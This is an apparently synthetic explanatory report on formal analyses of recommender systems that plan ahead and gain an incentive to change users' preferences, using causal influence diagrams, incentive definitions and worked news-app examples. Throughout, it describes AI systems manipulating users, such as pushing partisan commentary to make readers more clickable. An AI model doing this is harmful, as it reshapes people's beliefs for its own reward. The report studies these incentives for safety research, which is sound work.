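# When recommender systems that plan ahead gain an incentive to change their users: the formal analyses

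## What it means for a recommender to tamper with its users

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large collection of items, the few that a particular person will see, such as the next video, the top of a news feed or a product to go with one already in the basket. Operators usually judge such a system by engagement, meaning observable responses such as clicks, likes or viewing time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend away from systems that aim at a user's current wishes and towards systems that maximise long-term engagement. The latter are usually trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over a sequence of steps. YouTube and Meta have led some of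 the best-known work in this area.

A recommender trained to maximize later reward as well as immediate reward can benefit from its effects on people. If an article shown today makes a reader click more next week, training that counts next week's clicks credits today's article for them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term user tampering for cases where a recommender influences a user's preferences, opinions or beliefs as a means to higher later reward. Several groups have tried to establish, by proof, calculation or simulation, when a recommender has an incentive to do this. Their answers depend heavily on what they assume about how users change, what counts as reward and how far ahead the system plans.

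### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A news app that shows a reader one article at a time from three sources (local news, sport and partisan commentary) can illustrate all four.

The state is what the app has on record. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, the state in recent recommender research mainly encodes how recent recommendations performed. One typical design counts clicks in each content category over the last hour, the last six hours, the last day and so on. For the news app, the state can be six numbers, the count of articles shown and the count clicked for each source. An action is a recommendation of either a single item or a fixed-size group of items, called a slate. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise.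 The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. If the reader clicks on half of all local stories, for example, showing one always raises the count of local articles shown by one, and raises the count of local articles clicked by one with probability 0.5.

A policy is the rule by which the recommender chooses an action from what it observes, and training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. Either a horizon or a discount factor can determine how much future rewards count toward that total. The horizon *H* is the number of steps whose rewards count, so the objective is the expected value of *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*₍H₋₁₎. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the objective is the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … A click ten steps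 away counts for about a third as much as a click now if γ = 0.9, and about a thousandth as much if γ = 0.5, so a γ near 1 acts like a long horizon. A recommender is myopic if *H* = 1 or, equivalently, γ = 0, which means that training rewards it only for the current step.

To see what planning ahead changes, suppose the reader clicks on local news with probability 0.5, sport with probability 0.4 and commentary with probability 0.2. Each commentary article she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8, and nothing else about her changes. The table gives the expected number of clicks from two plans.

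| Horizon (articles shown) | Always local news | Always commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

No mixture of sources beats the better of these two plans at any horizon. For horizons of up to three articles, the best policy never shows commentary. At four the plans tie, and from five onwards the best policy shows only commentary, even though it is the source she likes least at the start. Replacing the fixed horizon with a discount factor produces the same kind of switch, at a γ of about 0.69. A myopic recommender always shows her local news.

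A myopic recommender gets no reward for later clicks, but its recommendations can still affect people. Carroll and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which systems without any long-term objective influenced users in systematically undesirable ways.

### The hidden user state

The table depends on the reader's current chance of clicking on commentary, which is not among the app's six numbers. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a thought experiment to show why a record of clicks cannot substitute for such quantities. Alice and Bob are university students who have just joined a media platform. The platform has recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's state is the same for both, but if it now recommends an article on federal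 politics, Alice is more likely to read it.

The two students differ in their user state, the hidden facts about a person, such as preferences, beliefs and mood, that determine how they respond to recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans add the user state to the MDP as an outside variable with two causal links. The user state at one step affects the record at the next, because it affects whether the user clicks. The recommendation at one step may also affect the user state at the next, because what people read can change what interests them. Kasirzadeh and Evans claim only that this second link may exist and don't specify a rule for it. They also let the user state depend on its whole past, whereas many models let it depend only on its latest value.

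In their view, removing the first link by keeping users' behaviour out of the record would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning, because a system with no trace of past responses cannot connect its recommendations to their later results.

The user dynamics are the rule for how a user's state changes, both on its own and in response to recommendations. Carroll and colleagues formalize this more fully in the 2022 paper. They represent a user's preferences and an item's features as lists of numbers of the same length, and the item's value to the user is the sum of the products of matching entries. Preferences are one part of a larger internal state, which holds everything that helps predict the user's long-term behaviour. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items, the user picks one, and the internal state moves to a new value with probabilities that depend on its current value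 and the slate. The recommender observes only the slates and choices. Statisticians call this structure a hidden Markov model.

A system can exploit a user's hidden state without observing it, because it needs only the patterns that state leaves in the data. In the news app, clicks on commentary become more frequent after a run of commentary articles, and a learning algorithm can learn that pattern from the click record without representing opinions or tastes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the general point that how users' preferences change is part of the environment, which a system has to model, at least implicitly, to maximise reward. User tampering in this sense does not require anyone, including the designers, to intend manipulation.

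### From Russell's argument to a formal question

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought this worry to a wide public in *Human Compatible* (2019). He notes that content-selection algorithms on social media typically maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what they present. The solution, he argues, is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like, because an algorithm can feed a predictable user items that he or she will probably click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect. On his account, the algorithm, like any rational entity, learns to modify its environment, here the user's mind, to raise its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and the erosion of the social contract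 in democracies among the consequences.

Russell's argument needs two repairs before anyone can test it. First, a recommender benefits from users whom the available items satisfy easily, and predictability alone isn't enough, since a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable. Carroll and colleagues restate the incentive in these terms in their 2022 paper. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more content to match them, or because a strong taste for one kind of content leads to more engagement than a lukewarm one. Second, the incentive requires a system that optimises over more than one step. Russell defines click-through only for the items currently on display, and a system that maximised only that would gain nothing from changing its user for later.

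In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell stressed that hundreds of nudges a day, for days on end, can greatly change a person's beliefs, preferences and opinions. In the news app example, if each commentary article raises the reader's chance of a click by 0.02 instead of 0.2, always showing commentary overtakes always showing local news from the 32nd article instead of the fifth. The weaker effect delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, and a heavy user may read 32 articles in a day.

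A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell says but doubts that current ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing so would be hidden by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also separates preferences from information. A recommender that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel may earn clicks on the follow-up videos without having changed what that person wants. The distinction is fair, but many formal models cannot express it because their user state combines everything that affects the response to an item. Another contribution to the discussion points out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications.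 That would give the system a theoretical incentive to change preferences if the features in its state were causally connected to them.

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers began to analyze formally a question previously discussed in books and forums. In 2020 Krueger, Maharaj and Leike linked the worry to auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a learning system changing the population it will face later, either by drawing in people who are easier to serve or by altering the people it already has. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues published graphical criteria for identifying an agent's incentives from a causal diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans applied that technique to recommenders that act many times, in work that circulated in 2021 and appeared in final form in 2023. In 2022 Carroll, Russell and colleagues proposed estimating, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift its users'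 preferences, while Farquhar, Carey and Everitt looked for training objectives that would remove the incentive. In 2024 Carroll, Russell and colleagues let the person's reward function change under the system's influence, which raises the question of which version of the person should do the judging.

### Four claims in one

Discussions of Russell's argument tend to run four claims together:

1. Recommendations change users.
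2. The change raises the recommender's reward.
3. An optimal policy brings the change about for the sake of that reward.
4. A trained system has learned such a policy.

Each can be true while the next is false, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

Showing that recommendations change users requires data about people. Carroll and colleagues (2022) sort existing attempts to estimate these effects into analyses of recorded interactions, simulations with hand-written user dynamics, and interventions with real users. With recorded interactions, it is unclear whether the feed changed the user's interests or the other way round. Simulations have the change built in, so they cannot show that it happens in real users. Interventions give the strongest evidence because researchers alter the recommendations and observe what follows, but they still need a baseline, since people's preferences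 shift without any recommender. Carroll and colleagues assume that every recommendation policy influences preferences to some degree, and add that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

Whether a change in users raises reward depends on how they respond to content over time and on what content is available. Suppose that repeated exposure raises a reader's chance of clicking on commentary from 0.2 to a ceiling of 0.45. The app gains nothing from changing her in this way, however far ahead it plans, because she still clicks on local news with probability 0.5. The relevant evidence is a comparison of engagement before and after such a change, or a calculation from a user model that has passed some test against data.

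For a given model, proofs or exact calculations can settle the claim about optimal policies. The claim can fail even when changing the user would eventually increase reward. In the original news app, with a horizon of three articles, recommending commentary loses more clicks at first than the policy has time to recover. A policy changes users "for the sake of that reward" if its recommendations depend on their effect on users. If it would make the same recommendations without that effect, the change is only a by-product. Causal diagrams capture part of this distinction by showing whether a decision can affect reward through the user's state, a property called an instrumental control incentive. All these results apply to real users only to the extent that the model's assumptions about them are accurate.

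What a trained system has learned is also an empirical question, this one about software. Training may never find an optimal policy, because the data are too few or too noisy, or because the algorithm settles on something good enough. The forum post's point about noise casts doubt on whether present systems discover the profitable change, but doesn't affect whether that change would be optimal. Kasirzadeh and Evans accordingly treat an incentive as necessary but not sufficient for tampering in a learned policy. Their test compares that policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Researchers can run both versions in a simulation. On a live platform, nobody can switch off people's capacity to change, so any evidence about deployed systems has to be less direct. A rise in engagement alongside a shift in users' opinions does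 not show that the system learned to produce the shift.

None of the four claims implies that the change is bad for the user. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. They also observe that influence which looks objectionable in a formal example can look welcome if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. If the news app offered long science features instead of partisan commentary, with every probability unchanged, the policy that drew a reader into partisanship would have the same incentive to give her a taste for science that she did not have before.

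## Proofs from causal diagrams with a single decision

Click totals alone cannot show whether an optimal policy changes users to gain reward or only as a by-product. Causal influence diagrams help by showing the routes from a recommendation to the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the incentive that a route through the user can create and proves which diagrams allow it.

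### Reading a diagram and filling it in

In a causal influence diagram, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Decision nodes stand for the choices of the system under study, utility nodes for the numbers that its training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. No arrows leave utility nodes. An arrow into a decision node instead marks something the system observes before it chooses.

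Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave if training makes it good at its objective.

A diagram shows which variables affect which, and structural functions specify how. Each node except the decision has a structural function, which computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from a chance factor of its own, such as whether the reader happens to be in a hurry. The chance factors are independent of one another and account for all the randomness in the model. A policy supplies the function for the decision node, so a policy and one draw of the chance factors together fix the value of every node. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

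Everitt and colleagues use the term "structural causal influence model" for a diagram together with its functions and probabilities. Infinitely many such models can share the same diagram, and much of what follows depends on whether a statement is about the diagram or about one model of it.

Their diagram of content recommendation has five nodes. The decision is which posts to show, the utility is clicks, and the structure nodes are the user's original opinions, the recommender's model of those opinions, and the opinions the user holds after the posts have had their influence. The arrows run as follows:

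- original opinions → model of opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explains how a single decision can change a user's opinions in time to affect the clicks. It counts clicks over a window of time and treats a whole series of posts as the one decision, so early posts can alter how the user responds to the rest.

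### The instrumental control incentive

In this diagram, posts affect clicks by appealing, or failing to appeal, to the user as he or she is, and they may also affect clicks by changing the user's opinions. The incentive that Everitt and colleagues define depends only on the second route, which they isolate with a two-stage hypothetical.

The first stage replaces the recommender's choice with some other series of posts, *d*, and records the opinions that the user ends up with. The second stage shows the posts that the recommender's policy selects, keeps every chance factor the same, and sets the user's opinions to those recorded in the first stage. If the number of clicks differs from the number without these changes, part of the recommender's reward depends on how its posts affect opinions. Philosophers and statisticians call this a nested counterfactual because the result of one hypothetical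 is an input to another.

In symbols, let *X* be any variable in the diagram and *U* the total reward. Write *X*(*d*) for the value *X* would take if something forced the decision to be *d*, and *U*(*x*) for the reward if something forced *X* to the value *x* while the policy chose as usual. Let *c* stand for the decision context, meaning the particular values that the system observes before choosing. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* in context *c* if, for every optimal policy,

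E[*U*(*X*(*d*)) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*]

where E is the expected value under that policy. Everitt and colleagues do not specify which *d* they mean. The definition in Carey and colleagues does, requiring that some alternative decision *d* makes the two sides differ, and the sensible reading of the 2021 formula is the same. The two versions differ slightly in another respect. In 2020 the context in which the inequality holds could vary from one optimal policy to another, whereas the 2021 definition fixes the context first.

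The difference between the two sides is the effect of the decision on reward by way of *X*, which the literature on causal mediation calls a natural indirect effect. For the recommender, the observed context is its model of the user's opinions, so an incentive may exist for some users and not for others. If a user is already partisan and no post will change her opinions, *X*(*d*) is the same for every *d* and the two sides are equal.

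### The path theorem

Checking the formula requires a full model, with every function and probability, but often only the diagram is available. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on *X* if at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive in at least one context. They prove that a diagram with one decision admits this incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node.

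The soundness half of the theorem states that there is never an incentive without a path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. If no such path exists, then either no path runs from the decision to *X*, or no path runs from *X* to any utility node. In the first case, forcing the decision to be *d* cannot change *X*, so *X*(*d*) equals the ordinary value of *X* for every draw of the chance factors, and forcing *X* to the value it already has changes nothing. In the second case, changing *X* does not affect the reward. Either way, *U*(*X*(*d*)) equals *U* in every draw, so the expected values are equal and there is no incentive. The proof does not depend on the policy being optimal or on any particular numbers, so it holds for every model that fits the diagram.

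Completeness, the other half, means that wherever such a path exists, some model has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by building a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the node before it, and all nodes off the path are 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If *X* is instead forced to the value it would have under *d* = 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the reward is 0. Because this differs from the optimal policy's reward of 1, the incentive is present.

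In the recommendation diagram, posts lead to influenced opinions and influenced opinions lead to clicks, so the diagram admits the incentive on influenced opinions. It also admits one on clicks, which is what the designers want. It admits none on the original opinions or on the recommender's model of them, because no arrow leads to either from the posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the incentive on influenced opinions might arise because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender may get more clicks by first showing posts that stir strong emotions.

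The theorem rules out the incentive when the path is missing, whatever the numbers are, but when the path exists it shows only that the incentive is possible for some numbers, which may not be those of a real system. The numbers in the completeness proof are contrived, with a reader whose clicks depend only on her opinion. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to break the path. The designer can't control how people respond to posts, so the arrow to remove is the one from opinions to reward, for instance by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones.

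### Four readers on one diagram

The news app with local news and partisan commentary shows how much the numbers matter. The single decision is a batch of ten articles, either all local news or all commentary. The reader starts out moderate, and the app's model of her is correct. A batch of commentary makes her partisan at once, and a batch of local news leaves her moderate. The table gives the expected clicks on each batch, by the reader's opinion, for four kinds of reader who all fit the recommendation diagram.

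| Reader | Local news, if moderate | Local news, if partisan | Commentary, if moderate | Commentary, if partisan | Best batch | Incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires a strong taste for commentary | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 | Commentary | Present |
| Acquires a weak taste for commentary | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | Local news | Absent |
| Acquires a weak taste and tires of local news | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | Local news | Present |
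| Likes commentary from the start | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | Commentary | Absent |

For the reader who acquires a strong taste, the app gets 5 clicks if it shows local news, which leaves her moderate, and 8 if it shows commentary, which makes her partisan, so commentary is the best batch. To test for the incentive, we keep commentary but set her opinion to moderate, as local news would have left it. Clicks fall from 8 to 2, so the incentive is present. The change in her opinion accounts for more than commentary's whole advantage, since without it commentary gets fewer clicks than local news.

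The incentive disappears if we lower one number, her clicks on commentary once she is partisan, from 8 to 4.5. Local news is then the best batch, with 5 clicks to 4.5. If we keep the local news but force her opinion to be the partisan one that commentary would have produced, she still clicks five times, so the two sides of the formula are equal. Both arrows on the path remain, since commentary still makes her partisan and partisans still click on commentary slightly more than moderates do. But making her partisan no longer adds enough clicks to make commentary the best batch, and her clicks on local news do not depend on her opinion.

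An instrumental control incentive on a user's opinions is not necessarily an incentive to tamper with them. For the reader who tires of local news, the best batch is again local news, which leaves her unchanged. Forcing her to be partisan would cut the clicks on local news from 5 to 3, so the formula still gives an incentive, even though the app gains by leaving her opinion alone. The definition requires only that the two sides of the formula differ, in either direction, and it counts keeping a variable where it is as a form of control.

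Ties between optimal policies cause another problem. Suppose partisans click on exactly five articles in a batch of commentary, so that both batches are optimal. The definition requires the inequality to hold for *every* optimal policy, and it fails for the policy of showing local news, so there is no incentive. But showing commentary is also optimal, and training could produce that policy and make the user partisan. The earlier version of the news app had a tie like this at a horizon of four articles. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a similar tie. Their recommender can show each user the genre he or she prefers, or show everyone addictive content, and both policies keep every user watching. When the incentive is absent, some optimal policy gains nothing from its effect on the variable, but other optimal policies may still have that effect.

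### Control, side effects and intention

Several ideas are easy to confuse with this incentive, the oldest being value of control, from decision analysis. A variable has positive value of control if the system could attain a higher reward were it also free to set that variable, in addition to making its own decision. Carey and colleagues object that this counts things a system cannot bring about. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but cannot force it. In the recommendation diagram, every node apart from the decision admits positive value of control, including the user's original opinions, which existed before any post appeared. Everitt and colleagues introduced the instrumental control incentive to keep only the variables that the decision can affect.

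In terms of diagrams, the instrumental control incentive is a stricter version of value of control, but for particular numbers neither implies the other. With the reader who acquires a strong taste, the app has an instrumental control incentive even though control of her opinion has no value, because the best batch already makes her partisan and 8 is the most the app could get under any opinion. If a reader has the same clicking habits but nothing on the app can shift her opinions, free control of her opinion would raise the clicks from 5 to 8. Control then has positive value, but there is no instrumental control incentive.

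The last row of the table shows a side effect. The reader who likes commentary from the start clicks on six articles whatever her opinion, so the app shows her commentary. She becomes partisan as surely as the reader with the strong taste, but the app has no instrumental control incentive on her opinion, because she would click just as much if she had stayed moderate. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition ignores side effects, even ones that every optimal policy produces. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about what recommenders do to public opinion, since the harm to the reader is the same. It is still the right choice for the narrower question of user tampering, because tampering means influence as a means to reward.

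Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), later defined impact incentives, which cover a system's influence on a variable whether that influence helps it gain reward or is only a side effect. A June 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues also includes impact incentives and updates the treatment of instrumental control. The definition and theorem above are the ones published in 2021.

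Ward and colleagues formally define intention in the same kind of model. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. He does intend to get the payment, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. Since an agent can act for several reasons at once, the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action just as good.

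The incentive test keeps the best posts and swaps in the opinion that other posts would have caused, while the intention test keeps the opinion and swaps in the other posts. Ward and colleagues prove that the two tests share a graphical criterion. A system can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to the reward, and any diagram with such a path has some model in which the system does intend it. For particular numbers, though, the two tests can give different results.

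They differ for the reader who acquires a strong taste. If she were going to become partisan whatever the app showed her, local news would still get only 5 clicks against 8 for commentary. So on Ward and colleagues' definition, the app intends to get the clicks but does not intend to make her partisan. The result changes for a reader whom partisanship makes more active in general, so that once partisan she clicks on 9 articles of local news or 8 of commentary. If she starts out moderate, with the usual 5 clicks on local news and 2 on commentary, the app does best by showing commentary, which gets 8 clicks against 5 for local news. If she were going to become partisan anyway, local news would be better, with 9 clicks. Here the app does intend to make her partisan, because commentary is worth showing only for that effect.

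The verdict on the strong taste seems wrong for this report's purposes. The app shows the reader commentary only because commentary will change her, and it would show local news if her opinion could not change. The definition misses this because commentary both creates her taste and does better once she has it. Guaranteeing the taste therefore makes commentary more attractive, and local news never becomes as good a choice. This pattern is close to what Russell fears from social media. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a comparison with a recommender whose posts have no effect on later preferences, which gives the more natural answer for both readers.

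Intention has an advantage over an instrumental control incentive for studying a trained system, because it describes the policy that a particular agent follows and depends on that agent's own model of the world. An instrumental control incentive is a property of a decision problem and its optimal policies, so it is present or absent before any system exists. Ward and colleagues also offer a version of intention that researchers can test from behaviour alone, by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to a game-playing agent from earlier experiments that had learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin normally was. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin.

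### What the single-decision analysis requires

Everitt and colleagues state several limits of their method, the most basic being that someone has to know the causal structure, which data on posts, opinions and clicks may not reveal. Their appendix compares two diagrams that predict the same data whatever policy the system follows. Only one has an arrow from the intermediate variable to the reward, so only that one shows the incentive. In the news app, for example, the record may show that readers given commentary become partisan and click more. It would look the same whether partisanship caused the clicks or commentary caused both separately. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention a related result, that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

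The authors consider this difficulty smaller than it looks, since many of the causal relationships follow directly from how someone designs the system and its objective. That is fair for the arrows into the decision and into the reward, which the designers control. But the question of tampering depends on the arrow from posts to opinions, which concerns people. Leaving out that arrow when it exists can produce a proof of safety for an unsafe system, which is a worse error than the false alarm that may result from drawing it when it does not exist.

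A diagram also cannot compare the strength of incentives, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The definition doesn't measure strength either, even when the numbers are known. If partisanship lowered local news clicks from 5 to 4.9 for the reader with the weak taste for commentary, an incentive would attach to her opinion where there was none before. It would count as present in the same sense as for the reader whose clicks fell from 8 to 2. Realistic numbers will rarely be exactly equal, so we should expect the incentive in almost every model whose diagram has the path, and we can infer little from its presence about what a recommender will do.

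Carey and colleagues caution that a system with no incentive to control a variable may still systematically act as though it had one, if that variable and another that the system does have an incentive to control are proxies for each other. For example, if a user's mood and political opinions move together, a recommender with an incentive to control only mood can still change opinions, even if a proof shows that it has no incentive to control them.

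Last, the theorem covers only one decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, this is adequate for supervised learning, for contextual bandits (systems that choose once per situation and learn from the immediate result), and for choosing a policy in a Markov decision process. For a long-running recommender, the one decision is then the entire policy, chosen before the first recommendation. The theorem can show that a policy may be worth choosing for its effect on users' opinions, but not at which steps, or in response to what observations, the recommender gains by changing them. Everitt and colleagues also note that causal relationships that themselves change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams.

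## A causal diagram of a recommender that acts many times

A recommender that shows one article after another decides again after every response. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore draw a causal influence diagram in which each recommendation has its own decision node. Their starting point is a diagram they call naive, which they take straight from the Markov decision process. At each step *t* it has a state *S*ₜ (the record of how recent recommendations performed), a recommendation *A*ₜ and a reward *R*ₜ, with these arrows:

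- *S*ₜ → *A*ₜ, because the recommender sees the record before it chooses
- *S*ₜ → *S*ₜ₊₁ and *A*ₜ → *S*ₜ₊₁, because the next record adds the latest result to the old one
- *S*ₜ → *R*ₜ and *S*ₜ₊₁ → *R*ₜ, because comparing the two records reveals whether the user clicked

In this diagram, every path from a recommendation to a reward passes only through records. The shortest path, *A*ₜ → *S*ₜ₊₁ → *R*ₜ, represents a click on the article just shown. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard incentives along such paths as intended and safe, because the training is meant to lead to records full of well-received recommendations.

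The naive diagram also implies that any two people with the same record are equally likely to click on the next article, but Alice and Bob are a counterexample. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user state, θₜ, as a hidden variable. An arrow runs from it to the next record (θₜ → *S*ₜ₊₁), and arrows run into it from the previous recommendation (*A*ₜ → θₜ₊₁) and from its own past.

The new arrows create new routes to reward. Suppose the news app opens with partisan commentary, which raises the reader's chance of clicking on commentary from 0.2 to 0.4 (*A*₁ → θ₂). If the second article is also commentary, the record after it is more likely to include a click (θ₂ → *S*₃), and that click is the second reward (*S*₃ → *R*₂). This route, *A*₁ → θ₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂, leads to the second reward but not the first, so a recommender trained on *R*₁ alone has no route to reward through a change in the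 user. Longer routes pass through several user states in turn and reach rewards many steps later.

### What the path can establish

Kasirzadeh and Evans write that an instrumental control incentive is "clearly present" on the user variable because that variable lies on a path from a recommendation to a reward. The path theorem in *Agent Incentives* supports the weaker conclusion that the diagram admits the incentive, meaning that at least one model with that diagram has it.

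The news app's diagram contains the route *A*₁ → θ₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂ whether the horizon is three articles or ten, but the incentive is present only with ten. With three, the best policy shows only local news. The reader's taste for commentary then has no effect on her clicks, so setting it to any value leaves the expected total at 1.5. With ten, the best policy shows only commentary. Setting her taste before the second article back to 0.2, where local news would have left it, lowers the expected total from 6.8 to 6.2.

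The disagreement is partly about words. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the incentive by the path itself, so their "present" is close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by "admits". They bring in the numbers through a separate concept, the instrumental goal, from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that a diagram can rule out such goals but can never establish that one exists.

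Kasirzadeh and Evans sometimes go beyond that limit. They often write only that a recommender "may" have an instrumental goal to influence its user. But they also say that their diagram demonstrates such a goal, and they conclude that tampering is learnable in practically all leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning, although those systems share the path and may not share the goal. In the 2021 preprint, they go further and call a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable".

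The theorem also covers only one decision, and this diagram has one for every article. One way around this is to treat the whole policy as the decision. A node Π, chosen before the first article, replaces the separate decisions, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and the rest become ordinary nodes that compute each recommendation from Π and the current record. The theorem then applies, and because there is still a path through the user, Π → *A*₁ → θ₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂, the diagram admits the incentive. The figure of 6.2 above comes from this kind of test, which sets the reader's taste to what it would have been under an entirely different policy.

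The drawback is that the recommender knows almost nothing when it makes this one decision. In the single-decision analysis, the incentive could be present for one observed user and absent for another. Here the observations arrive after the choice, so the test averages over all possible users, and effects of opposite sign on two kinds of user could cancel out.

The other way, which Everitt and colleagues also mention, is to keep the current recommendation as the decision and fix the policy for all later steps in advance. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by filling in the policy that the system would currently follow from the next step on. This ties the incentive to a particular step and record, but the answer now depends on the policy filled in. Take the news app with a horizon of five articles:

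| Later policy | Total if the first article is local news | Total if it is commentary | Incentive on the reader's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news, whatever the record | 2.5 | 2.2 | Absent |
| Commentary, whatever the record | 2.5 | 2.8 | Present |

Whichever kind of article the later policy recommends, the best first article is of the same kind. An algorithm that started from local news and tested one change at a time could therefore stay with local news, although five commentary articles would earn more. To find the gain, it would have to try several commentary articles in a row.

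### When tampering is learnable

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for an algorithm if and only if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user variable at one or more steps. They expect a sufficiently advanced system to act on such a goal. The definition of learnability concerns the problem a recommender faces, and a second definition concerns the policy it ends up with.

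The news app with a horizon of three articles is a hard case for this definition. The app can raise the reader's chance of clicking on commentary to 0.6 before the third article by showing commentary twice. This event increases the app's reward, because the third article can then earn 0.6 clicks where local news would earn 0.5. Both conditions for an instrumental goal hold, so the definition counts tampering as learnable. But a perfect learner would never tamper, because the two commentary articles earn 0.6 clicks in total, against 1.0 for two local news articles, and the app would give up 0.4 clicks to gain 0.1.

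The gap arises because the definition of an instrumental goal counts the reward an event leads to but not the reward given up to cause it. A stricter definition would call tampering learnable only if the best policy that changes the user earns more reward than the best policy that does not. That comparison requires the user dynamics, which causal diagrams do not include.

### When a recommender exploits it

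The definition for the trained system compares the policy π that the algorithm learned with the policy π′ that the same training would have produced if *A*ₜ had no effect on θₜ₊₁. The algorithm *exploits* user tampering if and only if π and π′ make different recommendations in at least one state.

This definition does not depend on harm or on whether the user would object. Suppose a reader clicks on a local news story with probability 0.5, or 0.3 if the previous story was also local, and always clicks on sport with probability 0.4. The best policy alternates between the two. If recommendations had no effect on her, she would never tire of local news, and the best policy would show it every time. Because the two policies differ, the app exploits user tampering by this definition when it alternates between local news and sport.

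More awkwardly, the definition can cover a recommender that has merely adapted to a change it had no reason to cause. Suppose three local stories about the town council get a reader interested in politics and raise her chance of clicking on commentary from 0.2 to 0.6. A myopic recommender shows her local news because it is the best choice at the time, learns that readers who have read three local stories tend to click on commentary, and switches to it. If reading had changed nobody, the same training would have kept it on local news. By the definition, this is exploitation, even though training gave no credit for later clicks and the recommender could gain nothing by changing her. It also had no instrumental goal, so tampering was exploited without being learnable. Kasirzadeh and Evans exclude that combination when they call learnability a necessary condition for exploitation.

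The verdict can also depend on how the reader's interests would develop if recommendations had no effect on her, which the definition does not specify. If her interests stay fixed, π′ shows local news forever. If her interest in politics grows after three articles whatever she reads, π′ makes the same recommendations as π at every record that π actually reaches.

Even in the drifting world the two policies differ somewhere, for instance after three sport articles, when only the drifting reader has come to like commentary. The recommender never produces that record, but the definition counts a difference in any state. The simulated platform that Kasirzadeh and Evans built makes 30 recommendations from three sources and has about 1.6 million possible records at which the recommender has to choose. Two identical training runs could easily produce policies that differ at a record they rarely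 visit.

Applying the definition requires training twice. On their simulated platform, Kasirzadeh and Evans instead train a recommender once, with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. They compare the learned policy with a random recommender and a simple rule of thumb, and they infer exploitation from the order in which the learned policy shows articles. The inference may be sound, but it isn't the test the definition describes.

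### Tampering with transitions

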